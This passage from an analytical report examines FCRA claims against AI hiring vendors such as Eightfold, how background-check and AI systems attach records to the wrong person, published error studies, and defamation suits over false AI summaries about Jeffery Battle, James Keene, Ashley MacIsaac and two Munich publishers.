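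The plaintiffs' best answer may be their allegation, unrelated to social media, that Eightfold keeps an applicant's data and can use it later to evaluate the same person for other jobs. Kistler applied to PayPal, Microsoft and Netflix. If something in her PayPal application affected the score that Netflix saw, Eightfold passed information about her from one employer to another, as credit bureaus do with lenders.

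The origin of the data also mattered in Tracee Sweet's case against LinkedIn, where the same federal court thought that LinkedIn was carrying out its members' wishes when it published job histories they had supplied. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026), expects a version of this argument here: if most of the data comes from applicants, a court could find that they control what the algorithm sees. But an applicant who sends in a résumé has not asked anyone to predict her next job title or call her an introvert. ZwillGen also points out that evaluations and predictions have counted as consumer reports in some circumstances, whether or not an algorithm produced them.

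At this stage the court has to assume the facts in the complaint are true, so Eightfold's denial that it scrapes social media should not be enough to end the case. The denial will matter if the parties exchange evidence.

### The precedent on Fannie Mae's software

The closest precedent on software suppliers is the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Fed. Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n* (2019), which binds the federal court in Northern California. Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and licenses them a program, Desktop Underwriter, that determines whether it would buy a given loan. According to *9th Circuit*, a note on the case by the law firm WBK, Fannie Mae would not buy a loan if the borrower had a foreclosure in the past seven years or a short sale (the sale of a home for less than the mortgage debt) in the past two. The program wrongly reported the Zabriskies' short sale as a foreclosure.

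The trial court found that Fannie Mae was a reporting agency because its software "evaluates" credit information, according to Hudson Cook's *Ninth Circuit Rules Fannie Mae Not Consumer Reporting Agency Under FCRA* (2019). The Ninth Circuit reversed, with one judge dissenting. In its first opinion, in January 2019, the court reasoned that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers and did not act for the purpose of supplying consumer reports. The court later replaced that opinion with an amended one. According to the summary on Justia's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the court based its amended holding on the second reason, finding that Fannie Mae is not a reporting agency "even if it assembles or evaluates consumer information" through the software.

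That revision hurts Eightfold. The January opinion would have helped any company that licenses software and leaves its customers to run it. The amended opinion leaves open whether such a company assembles or evaluates anything, so Eightfold would have to win on the question of purpose, where its position is much weaker than Fannie Mae's. Fannie Mae was going to buy the loans itself, and lenders used the program to check whether a loan met Fannie Mae's terms. Eightfold is not going to hire Kistler itself. It sells employers a ranking of applicants to help them decide whom to consider, which is very close to the statute's description of a report for employment purposes. It also can't argue, as Thomson Reuters did, that it keeps customers from using its product for hiring.

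Eightfold could borrow a different argument from the dissent in an earlier case over the same program. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Dismissal of Plaintiffs FCRA Complaint Against Fannie Mae* (2017) reports that in January 2017 the Ninth Circuit revived a suit by James and Katherine McCalmont that a lower court had dismissed. Judge Bea, dissenting in *McCalmont v. Fed. Nat'l Mortg. Ass'n*, thought the program's output contained no information about the McCalmonts because it showed only whether Fannie Mae could buy the loan. Eightfold has similarly described its score as "not a stand-alone score for a candidate" but a match between the candidate and the job's requirements.

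The argument would also apply to a landlord's verdict that an applicant fails the rental criteria, which matches a person against a set of requirements but still reveals something about the person. The majority in *McCalmont* was not persuaded by the argument. The decision was unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, and Fannie Mae won in *Zabriskie* two years later. But *McCalmont* suggests that a suit like Kistler's can get past a motion to dismiss even if the company wins in the end.

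*Zabriskie* is therefore a poor fit for a vendor that adds outside data, and its final reasoning is not a much better fit for one that relies on résumés alone. Outside data matters for a different element, "assembling or evaluating". A company that combines a résumé with a GitHub profile and another employer's records is assembling information in the ordinary sense. If it uses only the résumé, the plaintiffs have to rely on "evaluating", and Eightfold can reply that the employer does the evaluating with Eightfold's tool.

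### The circular on algorithmic scores

For about six months, the plaintiffs had official support on this point from the CFPB's *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024). The bureau concluded that employers could not use such products without following the FCRA, reasoning that a score from an outside company can serve the same purpose in a hiring decision as a credit report does in a lending decision.

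The more contentious part was about which vendors count as reporting agencies. In the passages Outten & Golden quote, the bureau said a vendor could "assemble" or "evaluate" information if it drew on sources other than the employer receiving the report, such as public data or its other customers. A vendor could also do so by collecting consumer data to train a scoring algorithm.

The test of outside sources is sensible because it separates a company that brings in new information from one that only processes the employer's records. *AI and Other Decision-Making Tools* (2024), by lawyers at Jackson Lewis in National Law Review, illustrates the test with sales staff. A vendor that only summarizes an employer's own sales figures is not a reporting agency, but it might be one if its AI tool compares those figures with public consumer data.

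The point about training applies much more widely, because almost every vendor of AI scores has trained a model on data about people or bought one from a company that did. If that counted as assembling information, the distinction between processing an employer's records and adding to them would nearly disappear. It is also a stretch to say that a vendor has assembled information *on Kistler* because its model learned from other people's careers.

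The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, and job seekers' protection under the FCRA has since been in what FindLaw calls a "legal grey area". The withdrawal did not change the statute, because a circular only sets out an agency's reading of the law. The definitions of a consumer report and a reporting agency are the same as before, applicants can still sue, and the FTC and the states can still bring cases. Kistler's lawyers can make every argument in the circular themselves.

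The plaintiffs can no longer present the circular as the bureau's current view, though, and this could affect the damages. Federal law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation only if the violation was willful. The plaintiffs cite the circular to show that Eightfold knew the law applied to it, but their complaint does not mention that the bureau had withdrawn the circular eight months earlier. Both women had applied for jobs through Eightfold for years, but the applications they describe date from July and December 2025, when the circular was no longer in force. A company could have concluded from the withdrawal that the government had abandoned its interpretation. A court might therefore find that Eightfold is a reporting agency and still not award the largest payments under the federal law.

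### What a vendor that accepts the law has to do

A screening company that uses AI is still covered by the FCRA. If a background-check company used a model to flag threats in an applicant's social media posts for an employer, those flags would be part of a consumer report. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold has an unfair advantage over businesses that offer similar services and routinely comply with California law, but the complaint doesn't name any such businesses.

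Suppose the warehouse in Columbus ranks applicants with a tool whose vendor accepts that it is a reporting agency. The warehouse gives notice, gets permission and certifies compliance as it would for a background check, and the tool gives Thomas Keller a score of 1.5. If the manager wants to reject him because of the score, she has to send him the report first. Keller might see that the tool has recorded his years as a supervisor as a clerk's job, or has added a stretch of unemployment from another Thomas Keller's profile. He can dispute the item, and the vendor has to investigate and correct it.

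These steps suit a background check on one leading candidate, but a ranking tool scores everyone who applies. If 2,000 people apply for one job, the warehouse might owe copies to most of the 1,999 it turns down, depending on how much the scores influenced its decisions. The main expense would be handling disputes, since the copies can be emailed. Some disputes would also have no clear answer, because the vendor can check a job title with a former employer but can't check a prediction that Keller would do badly on the night shift.

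TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators should handle such matters and that courts should not stretch decades-old consumer reporting laws to cover them. The practical difficulties are a good reason for Congress to write rules for ranking tools, but a weaker one for a court to read "evaluating" as if it excluded software. The law's age is also a weak argument, since a speaker in the 1970 debate already feared that people would become "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine".

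Eightfold says candidates can view and correct their information. If so, it may already have some of the systems it would need to comply. An applicant who sees only her own job history, however, can fix a wrong date but won't know that she scored 1.5 or that the software labeled her an introvert.

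## How information gets attached to the wrong person, and how often

If a ranking tool adds another Thomas Keller's unemployment to the applicant's profile, every word of the addition can be true. It is just in the wrong profile. This is an identity mismatch, which means attaching true information about one person to another person. Reports and AI summaries can also be wrong about Keller in other ways. Take the statement that a court convicted him of theft in 2019:

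- It is an identity mismatch if the court convicted a different Thomas Keller.
- It is a fabrication if there was no such case and the model made it up.
- It is outdated if the court did convict him but has since expunged the conviction.
- A report that mentions only the theft charge, and not that the judge dismissed it, contains no false statement but misleads by omission.

The hiring manager in Columbus can expose a fabricated case with one phone call to the county clerk, who will find no record of it. But if the case is real and belongs to someone else with the applicant's name, the same call makes the error more convincing. The clerk finds the file and confirms that the defendant was Thomas Keller, and unless the manager thinks to ask for his date of birth, she feels sure that he is her applicant.

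Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, sort the errors that language models make about people into eight kinds, one of which is identity. In one of their examples, a model merges two American senators named Grundy into one man who served from 1929 to 1930 and "again" from 1829 to 1838. Other cases are harder to sort. In 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had written about. Other people had committed the crimes, so this was an identity mismatch in the sense used here, but Bernklau's only link to them was his name on the articles, not a name he shared with a perpetrator. Magnussen and Böhme classify the case separately, as a wrong "role".

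A search of several AI incident databases found very few documented cases. In many of these, someone had made a legal complaint or complained to the AI provider.

### How screening companies match records

Screening companies' matching criteria range from crude to strict. In the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), the bureau described the crudest method, which links a record to a person because the first and last names agree, with no address, date of birth or Social Security number to confirm it. The bureau considered this far below the FCRA's accuracy standard. (The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.)

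Even when a company compares more identifiers, it can choose how closely they must agree. Exact matching requires the same spelling and the same date. It misses a Thomas Keller whom a clerk entered as "Tom Keller" or "Thomas Kellar", so companies also use loose matching, which tolerates some differences. The CFPB cites an FTC complaint alleging that RealPage, a tenant-screening company, required an exact match only on the last name and accepted a "soft" match on the first name, middle name and date of birth.

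Researchers who link large files often match records at several levels of strictness. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025), a statistics paper, describes six levels for matching against a file of 214 million American voters. The strictest required the same first name, last name, state and full date of birth, and the loosest required only the name and the year of birth. At every level, the researchers accepted a match only if it was unique. They considered matching on first initial and last name, but this produced "clearly erroneous matches".

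Another common method is probabilistic matching. The program gives each pair of records a score, which rises when a field agrees and falls when it disagrees. Agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on "Smith". The company then sets a minimum score for accepting a match. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) shows what different minimums do, using North Carolina's voter rolls:

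| Minimum score | People matched to some record | Matches that led to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 91.2% |
| 0 (the default) | 88% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 51% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 27% | 99.8% |

Requiring a score of at least 20 removes nearly all the wrong links but also leaves about half of the people without a match. Raising the minimum further loses more matches and gains nothing. A screening company faces a similar choice, but its customers pay it to find convictions. An employer may complain about a conviction the company missed, but is less likely to notice a reported one that belongs to someone else.

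Court records can be hard to match to the right person because many contain few identifiers. A landlord who files for eviction often doesn't know the tenant's date of birth. Courts also keep such details out of public files to protect people from identity theft. Federal rules, for example, generally allow court filings to include only the year of a person's birth and the last four digits of their Social Security number.

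In July 2017, according to the CFPB, the national credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion adopted a stricter standard that required every public record in a credit report to have a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth. By April 2018 they had stopped reporting civil judgments and tax liens, presumably because too few of those records met the standard. Other reporting agencies still include them.

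### Five hundred people with the same name

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows why a date of birth helps. Suppose that 25 million people in the United States have a criminal record and that 1 person in 50,000 is named Thomas Keller. Then about 500 people with records have that name. A company that searches the whole country by name alone for an applicant named Thomas Keller would find all of them, even if the applicant has no record.

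Now suppose the company also requires the date of birth to match. A span of 55 years has about 20,000 dates, so a stranger has roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing the applicant's. The expected number of false matches falls from 500 to 0.025 (500 ÷ 20,000). About one applicant in 40 with a name this common would get a stranger's record.

If 1 person in 10,000 has an applicant's name, 2,500 people with records share it, and the expected rate is about one false match for every eight applicants with a name that common. Some real names are about this common. The CFPB cites a count of more than 30,000 Americans named James Smith.

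The manager has a report with a conviction in front of her and needs to know how likely it is to be the applicant's. The search matches only one applicant in 40 to a stranger's record, but a much larger share of the matches are wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people with names as common as Keller's apply for jobs, and 100 have a record. The search correctly matches those 100 and matches about 25 others to strangers' records, so one match in five is wrong. Among 1,000 applicants with names as common as James Smith, it finds the same 100 correct matches and about 125 wrong ones. Most of the matches are then wrong, although every one agrees on first name, last name and date of birth.

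ProPublica reports that researchers found more than 2.8 million pairs of 2012 voting records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. They estimated that about 30,000 of these pairs were one person recorded as voting twice, and that the other 99 percent were two different people. The share of false matches is this high because hardly anyone votes twice, so there are few true matches to find. A similar problem would arise in criminal record checks for a job that attracts few people with criminal records.

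Companies can get fewer false matches than calculated by searching only where the applicant has lived. But looser date matching produces many more. If a company accepts any date in the right month and year, the expected number of false matches for Keller rises to about 0.8. If it requires only the right year, the number rises to about 9.

### Twins, relatives and aliases

The calculation wrongly assumes that each person's name and birth date are random and independent of other people's. Twins have the same date of birth, usually the same surname and, for many years, the same address. Only the first name separates them, so a system that is lenient about first names can easily confuse Austin Fraase with his brother Aaron. A father and son with the same name may have lived together for decades. Their birth dates differ, but that doesn't help identify which of them an eviction record refers to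 if it contains only a name and an address.

Unrelated people with the same name also tend to be close in age, because first names go in and out of fashion. Birth dates in databases are less varied than real ones. In the voter file used in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, unusually many fell on January 1 and on the first of each month, probably because someone had filled in missing dates that way. A match on January 1 is therefore weaker evidence that two records belong to the same person than a match on January 17.

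The risk of being mistaken for someone else is higher in groups with less varied surnames. According to the CFPB, 26 surnames covered a quarter of the Hispanic population in the 2010 census, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Black and Asian Americans also have less varied surnames than non-Hispanic white people. The same matching rule will therefore produce more mistakes about a Maria Garcia than about a Thomas Keller.

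Aliases cause a different problem because they give one person several names to match. In Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, the criminologist Robert Stewart describes a man who had two drug convictions from decades ago and had once used an alias. Another man, who had a very long record, had used a similar alias, and the screening company linked all of his charges to the first man. Stewart says this helps explain why the first man always had trouble getting a decent job.

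Some false matches are coincidences. Accurso's *Systemic Failures in Background Check Reporting Is Ruining Lives* describes how one man in the same study lost a job over an assault on a police officer in another state. The offender shared his name, his birthday and three of the last four digits of his Social Security number. If digits are assigned at random, about 90 in a million people with a name as common as Keller's in the example would have a false match this close. That is rare for any one applicant, but a large industry will produce such cases regularly.

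### How a language model merges two people

A chatbot asked "who is Thomas Keller from Columbus?" has less identifying information than a screening company has. About 1 in 375 of the country's residents live in Columbus, so in the example above, one or two people with records would share Keller's name and live in the city. A date of birth would narrow the search about 50 times as much as the city does.

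The search matches only the letters of the name, so it finds pages about any Thomas Keller. The passages that the system copies from those pages can lack the details that identify their subject. For example, a news story might give a defendant's age and street in its first paragraph and then call him "Keller" in the rest. If the system passes only a later paragraph to the model, the model doesn't receive his age or street.

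In a well-run database, each person has a record key, a number that ties every address, job and conviction to that person. The passages in the model's input have no such key, so the model has to infer from the surrounding words which Keller "pleaded guilty to theft". It also has to join the facts into a readable paragraph. After introducing a logistics supervisor, it may well begin the next sentence with "He", and readers will assume that "he" is the supervisor.

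In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) produced this error on purpose. They collected 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved the five most relevant 100-word passages, which covered two different people on average. They then asked five language models to write a short biography with citations, using only those passages.

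One model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Both dates are on Wikipedia, but they belong to two different men of that name. The birth date is a swimmer's, and the death date is that of a man from American football.

FActScore, a standard fact-checking method, would give this biography a score of 100 percent. It breaks a text into short statements, looks each one up separately, and reports the share that the source supports. Each statement in the biography is true of some Dick Hanley. Checking the citations has the same weakness, because each link leads to a page that supports the sentence it accompanies. If the AI answer about Keller has merged two men, the manager can click on every link without finding the error.

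Chiang and Lee's own measure, D-FActScore, changes the order of the check:

1. It groups the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. It finds the one real person who best fits the group.
3. It checks every statement in the group against that person's page and no other.

If a paragraph about Keller contains ten statements, six true of the applicant and four true of a namesake, its FActScore is 100 percent and its D-FActScore is 60 percent. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways:

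| Model | True of somebody with the name (FActScore) | True of the person described (D-FActScore) | People a reader would see in the text | People actually in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The Llama model scores better than Tulu on the standard check and worse on the other. Chiang and Lee found that it was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each statement accurate, but bad at separating sentences about different people. A 70-billion-parameter version did hardly any better in their automatic scoring.

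These models date from 2023, so the percentages are not a guide to current systems. Even then, ChatGPT's answers usually made clear that there were two people. But each passage came with the title of its Wikipedia article, which made the test easier when the title was as helpful as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Web pages about private individuals rarely have such labels, and Chiang and Lee expected models to do worse on the open web. A better model will make better use of the clues on a page, but it can't recover a birth date that the page never contained. At most, it can detect that the page doesn't make clear which Keller it is about.

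The problem persists, and people who work on search visibility have a name for it. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls it "entity conflation". Search answers also go wrong about named subjects in other ways. Bonk (2026), in *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers*, covers a ruling on summaries that linked two Munich publishers to scams.

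### Measured errors in background checks

The most detailed comparison of commercial background checks with official records comes from New Jersey. For *The Problem with Criminal Records*, Lageson and Stewart (2024) interviewed 101 people about their records and obtained three documents on each: the official state record, a background check from a company that the FCRA covers, and a report from a people-search site, which they classed as unregulated by federal law. The state links its records to people by fingerprint, while the companies have to rely on names, aliases and birth dates.

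The table combines the study's results for people with the counts of individual charges that Accurso reports.

| | Regulated background check | People-search site |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one charge that the state record lacked | 60% | 50% |
| People with at least one official charge missing | 90% | 92% |
| Official charges missing, out of 1,323 | 672 (51%) | 1,065 (80%) |
| Reported charges that the state record lacked | 472 (42%) | 715 (73%) |

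The regulated company found far more of the real charges than the people-search site did, and a larger share of what it reported was correct, although it looks worse in the first row. One participant had two drug convictions on his state record, and the regulated check added 78 other charges, including armed robbery and arson. A few people like him can account for a large part of the 472.

The study counted any charge that was missing from the state record, whatever the reason, so the 60 percent is not the rate of identity mismatch. One woman's regulated report showed two counts of attempted murder. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder after a minor collision with a police car, but a judge dismissed those charges and she was convicted of something less serious. The problem in her report was missing or outdated information rather than a mismatch. A real charge from another state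 could also look like an error, unless the interview cleared it up.

Legal aid organizations referred all 101 participants to the researchers, and people who seek legal help are probably more likely than others to have had trouble with their records. Every participant had also been charged with something at least once, so the study can't show how often a background check gives a criminal record to someone who has none, which is what would have happened to Keller. Nobody seems to have measured that rate well.

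### Measured errors in credit reports

The FTC's study of credit reports, which it sent to Congress in December 2012, used a sample that resembled the general public. Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that 1,001 people reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper. The helper encouraged them to dispute any mistake they found that could affect their credit. The researchers counted an error as confirmed if the credit bureau then changed the report.

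Of the 262 people who disputed something, 206 got a change, which is 21 percent of the whole sample. The change altered the credit scores of 129 people. It moved 5 percent of participants into a better risk category, so the error had probably been making their loans more expensive.

This method can overcount or undercount errors. A bureau must also delete items it can't verify, some of which may be correct, and it may refuse to fix a real mistake. When the FTC later surveyed 121 people with unresolved disputes, 84 still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong, and 37 had come to accept it.

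The most common confirmed errors were in balances, late payments and debts in collection. Mithal gave no separate figure for debts that belonged to someone else. The study predates the bureaus' stricter standard for public records, so today's error rate could be quite different.

### Tests of AI answers

There seems to be no equivalent study of what AI systems write about ordinary people. OpenAI has used PersonQA, a test made up of questions about publicly available facts on people. A test of this kind overrepresents people with a lot of public information, and a wrong answer counts the same whether the model invented it or took it from someone with the same name. In 2026, Magnussen and Böhme called for dedicated benchmarks on the accuracy of personal data and said they wanted to develop one.

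The largest recent test of AI search summaries covered general knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the startup Oumi, on behalf of the New York Times, ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The AI Overviews at the top of the results page were right 85 percent of the time in the first round and 91 percent in the second, after Google had switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

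The share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37 percent in the first round to 56 percent in the second. For someone trying to verify a description of Keller, that increase may matter more than the improvement in accuracy. In one failure that concerned a person, Google's system found a page that listed the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but still answered that there was no record of his induction.

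Google called the study flawed, and some of its objections are fair. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI built from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so they are harder than typical searches. Some of the benchmark's answers are incorrect, and Oumi graded the results with an AI model that also makes mistakes. Even so, questions with one short, settled answer are a poor substitute for questions about someone like a warehouse supervisor, for whom a search may find three web pages, two of them about other people.

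Another kind of test measures how often models guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives models factual questions and looks at the ones each model did not answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of those questions where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. According to The Decoder, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate 38 percentage points lower than the earlier Gemini 3.

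The "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 80 percent would not mean that 80 percent of what the model writes is false. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 80 percent of the other five gives four wrong answers. A model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses wrong on 10 percent of the rest gives five, even though its hallucination rate is much lower.

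Still, the rate is relevant to private individuals. A model may have no information about Thomas Keller, so almost every question about him falls into the group that the firm measures. A model with a high rate would therefore probably make something up about him more often than a model with a low one. But the rate is a poor guide to how often a model with a search engine will describe the wrong Keller, because that model has a source and so may answer rather than abstain.

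### Why the numbers cannot be compared

The 60 percent figure from New Jersey is the share of people with a false charge, while the 9 percent figure for AI Overviews is the share of answers that were wrong, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is more accurate than background checks. If AI summaries each contained ten statements, and each statement had an independent 91 percent chance of being right, 61 percent of the summaries would contain at least one error. The closeness to the New Jersey figure is a coincidence, but the example shows how much an error rate depends on the unit being counted.

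The studies also differ in what they examined. Lageson and Stewart studied people with criminal charges, the FTC studied a cross-section of consumers, and Oumi asked trivia questions. A model can decline to answer, and the credit study had no equivalent outcome. One of the mistakes in Oumi's test was a wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, an error that doesn't affect anyone's employment.

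A fair comparison would test background checks and AI systems on the same people. Researchers would recruit volunteers with and without criminal records, with common and rare names, most of them not public figures. They would establish the facts about each person from fingerprint-based records and interviews, as Lageson and Stewart did, and order an ordinary background check. They would then ask several AI systems about each person, giving a name and city in one version of the question and more identifiers in another. They would repeat each question because AI Overviews can give different answers to the same search seconds apart.

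Someone would have to decide whether each statement in either document was correct and, if not, whether it was about someone else, fabricated, outdated or misleading by omission. The researchers would also record what each document left out and when an AI system declined to answer. They could then report errors per statement and per person for both kinds of document.

If 2.5 percent of people get a stranger's record, as in the calculation for Keller, measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take a sample of about 940 people. The 101 participants in New Jersey would be far too few, but the FTC recruited 1,001.

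Magnussen and Böhme favor a benchmark that would be cheaper because it tests only the language model, measuring whether the model alters the personal data it receives. It would catch a model that combines accurate pages about two different Kellers into one person. But if the search engine finds only pages about the wrong Keller, the model can summarize them perfectly and pass the test, and the manager in Columbus will still read about another man's conviction.

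## Lawsuits by people whom an AI system described falsely

If the manager in Columbus turns Keller down because of another man's conviction, and the FCRA does not cover the AI answer, Keller's main option is to sue the deployer for defamation. People have brought such suits since 2023, but no American court had awarded damages in a defamation case over an AI chatbot by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. None of the American rulings described below has awarded damages since.

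### What a plaintiff has to prove

An American defamation plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them, of a kind that damages a reputation, that the statement reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm. Lawyers call the second requirement publication, even if only one person read the statement.

States divide these elements differently. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware ruling, Adams (2026) counts five. Under a doctrine called defamation per se, Delaware does not require plaintiffs in some categories of case to prove a specific loss. Tennessee has no such doctrine, but it accepts humiliation or emotional distress as harm.

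How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a public figure. A private person like Keller usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to show, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in 1964 to protect the press. It is called "actual malice", though it does not require ill will. Someone prominent on only one topic can count as a public figure for that topic.

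If the defendant is an organization, the plaintiff must also trace actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, these would be the reporter and the editor. But when a search engine generates a paragraph about someone, nobody at the company reads it first. Public figures who sue over AI summaries have therefore relied heavily on notice. They complain to the company, and when the system makes more false statements about them, they argue that the company already knew about the problem.

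### Two men named Battle

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran who has an aviation education business and calls himself "The Aerospace Professor". In 2023 he found that a search for his name on Microsoft's Bing produced a short AI summary that described him and Jeffrey Leon Battle as one person. Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently, belonged to the "Portland Seven", whom Knowing Machines describes as Americans who tried to join the Taliban after September 11.

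BCLP's *AI & Your Business* (2024), a law firm's overview of libel risks, quotes the summary as reading "also known as The Aerospace Professor, However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years". The prison sentence was for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The summary switches from one man's biography to the other's at the word "However". It linked to the Wikipedia page on Jeffrey Leon Battle, so a reader who clicked would have found the conviction confirmed.

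BCLP calls this kind of identity mismatch "libel by juxtaposition" and distinguishes it from fabrication, or "libel by hallucination", where the text is simply untrue. A mismatch can be defamatory even though each half of the sentence is true of someone, because defamation depends on what the statement conveys about the plaintiff. This one conveyed that the Aerospace Professor had gone to prison for waging war on his country.

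No court has ruled on Battle's claims. He sued Microsoft in July 2023 without a lawyer, on seven grounds including libel, product liability and assault. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), he had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003, and its terms required users to take disputes over the company's services, including Bing, to private arbitration. Microsoft said he had accepted the latest version on October 12, 2023, by clicking a button labeled "Next". That was three months after he sued, but the 2022 version contained the same clause. Battle did not address the substance of Microsoft's arguments, and in October 2024 the judge sent the case to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold. BCLP expected that the public might never learn the result.

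Such a clause could keep many people in Battle's position out of court. It covered his complaint about what Bing told other people simply because he had a Microsoft account. Someone who had never agreed to Microsoft's terms could have stayed in court, but large technology companies have so many users that a person they describe falsely is quite likely to be a user too.

### James Keene and the life sentence

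According to James Keene, an author and television producer, Google's AI Overviews described him in May 2025 as serving life without parole. Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, is serving that sentence. The Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatizes Keene's work with the FBI after a drug conviction, when he befriended Hall in prison and tried to get a confession.

Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small trade site, describes the allegations. One Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that Keene was serving a life sentence, but the Wikipedia article did not include that claim. A later one specified that the sentence was for murdering three women. When someone asked about his net worth, Google answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity".

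Keene and Hall do not share a name, so this is not a mismatch like Battle's. It looks more like the error in which Bing's Copilot described the court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Any page about Keene's work for the FBI is likely to discuss Hall as well. A date of birth would not help much, because the system seems to have found pages about the right man and then confused his role with Hall's.

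Keene says he complained to Google twice in late May 2025 and again after June 27. He says Google apologized privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He sued in Illinois, and the case moved to federal court that September. In a January brief, Google argued that ordinary users would not take the Overviews as fact because they come with disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case go ahead. According to Bot Mutiny, he treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and considered it a disputed question whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. On October 14 Keene filed an amended complaint with several new statements:

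- On June 15, 2026, an Overview had him serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina.
- On July 8, another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On September 27, he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On September 28, an Overview described a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

The first of these helps Keene most. If Google apologized in 2025 for the invented life sentence and its system repeated it in June 2026, he can argue that the company knew of this error and did too little about it. The other three are weaker. Keene denies ever selling guns or being a kingpin, but he does have a drug record, and courts generally ask whether the gist of a statement is true. It's also unclear whether a company that was warned about an invented life sentence therefore knew its system might later exaggerate a real drug conviction.

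The complaint names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results, which should help Keene prove publication. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page but "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph, with periods where the commas should be.

### The concert that did not take place

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of an AI Overview about him in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted him with it and canceled one of his concerts, as Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports. According to his statement of claim, the summary described him as being on the national sex offender registry and having convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. MacIsaac says the information came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

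MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for 1.5 million dollars. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* expected the case to test how courts treat liability for false AI summaries. The case appeared strong, because Canadian courts don't require public figures to prove actual malice, and they generally presume that a defamatory statement is false and caused damage. MacIsaac also had direct evidence of harm. Besides claiming defamation, he argued that Google was liable for the Overview's "defective design" and should have known that it could produce falsehoods, according to 105.9 The Region.

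Turtle Island News' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* reports that MacIsaac dropped the suit at the end of July 2026. No court had tested any of his claims by then, and the First Nation had already apologized to him publicly.

### The Munich publishers

The clearest win so far went to two companies, the German publishing house Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*, in *The Batch*, reports that when people searched for the companies' names with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, Google's AI Overview answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. The system had confused the publishers with other firms suspected of fraud.

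The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) points out that one of the Overview's sources, a law firm's warning notice, was real but concerned a different company. A reader could have followed the link and found the warning, with the same result as in Battle's case.

The publishers notified Google on February 2, 2026, and a similar Overview appeared on February 10, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. On May 28 the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google to stop making the false claims or pay a fine. On the main legal question, the court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement rather than a pointer to what other people have written, as an ordinary search result is.

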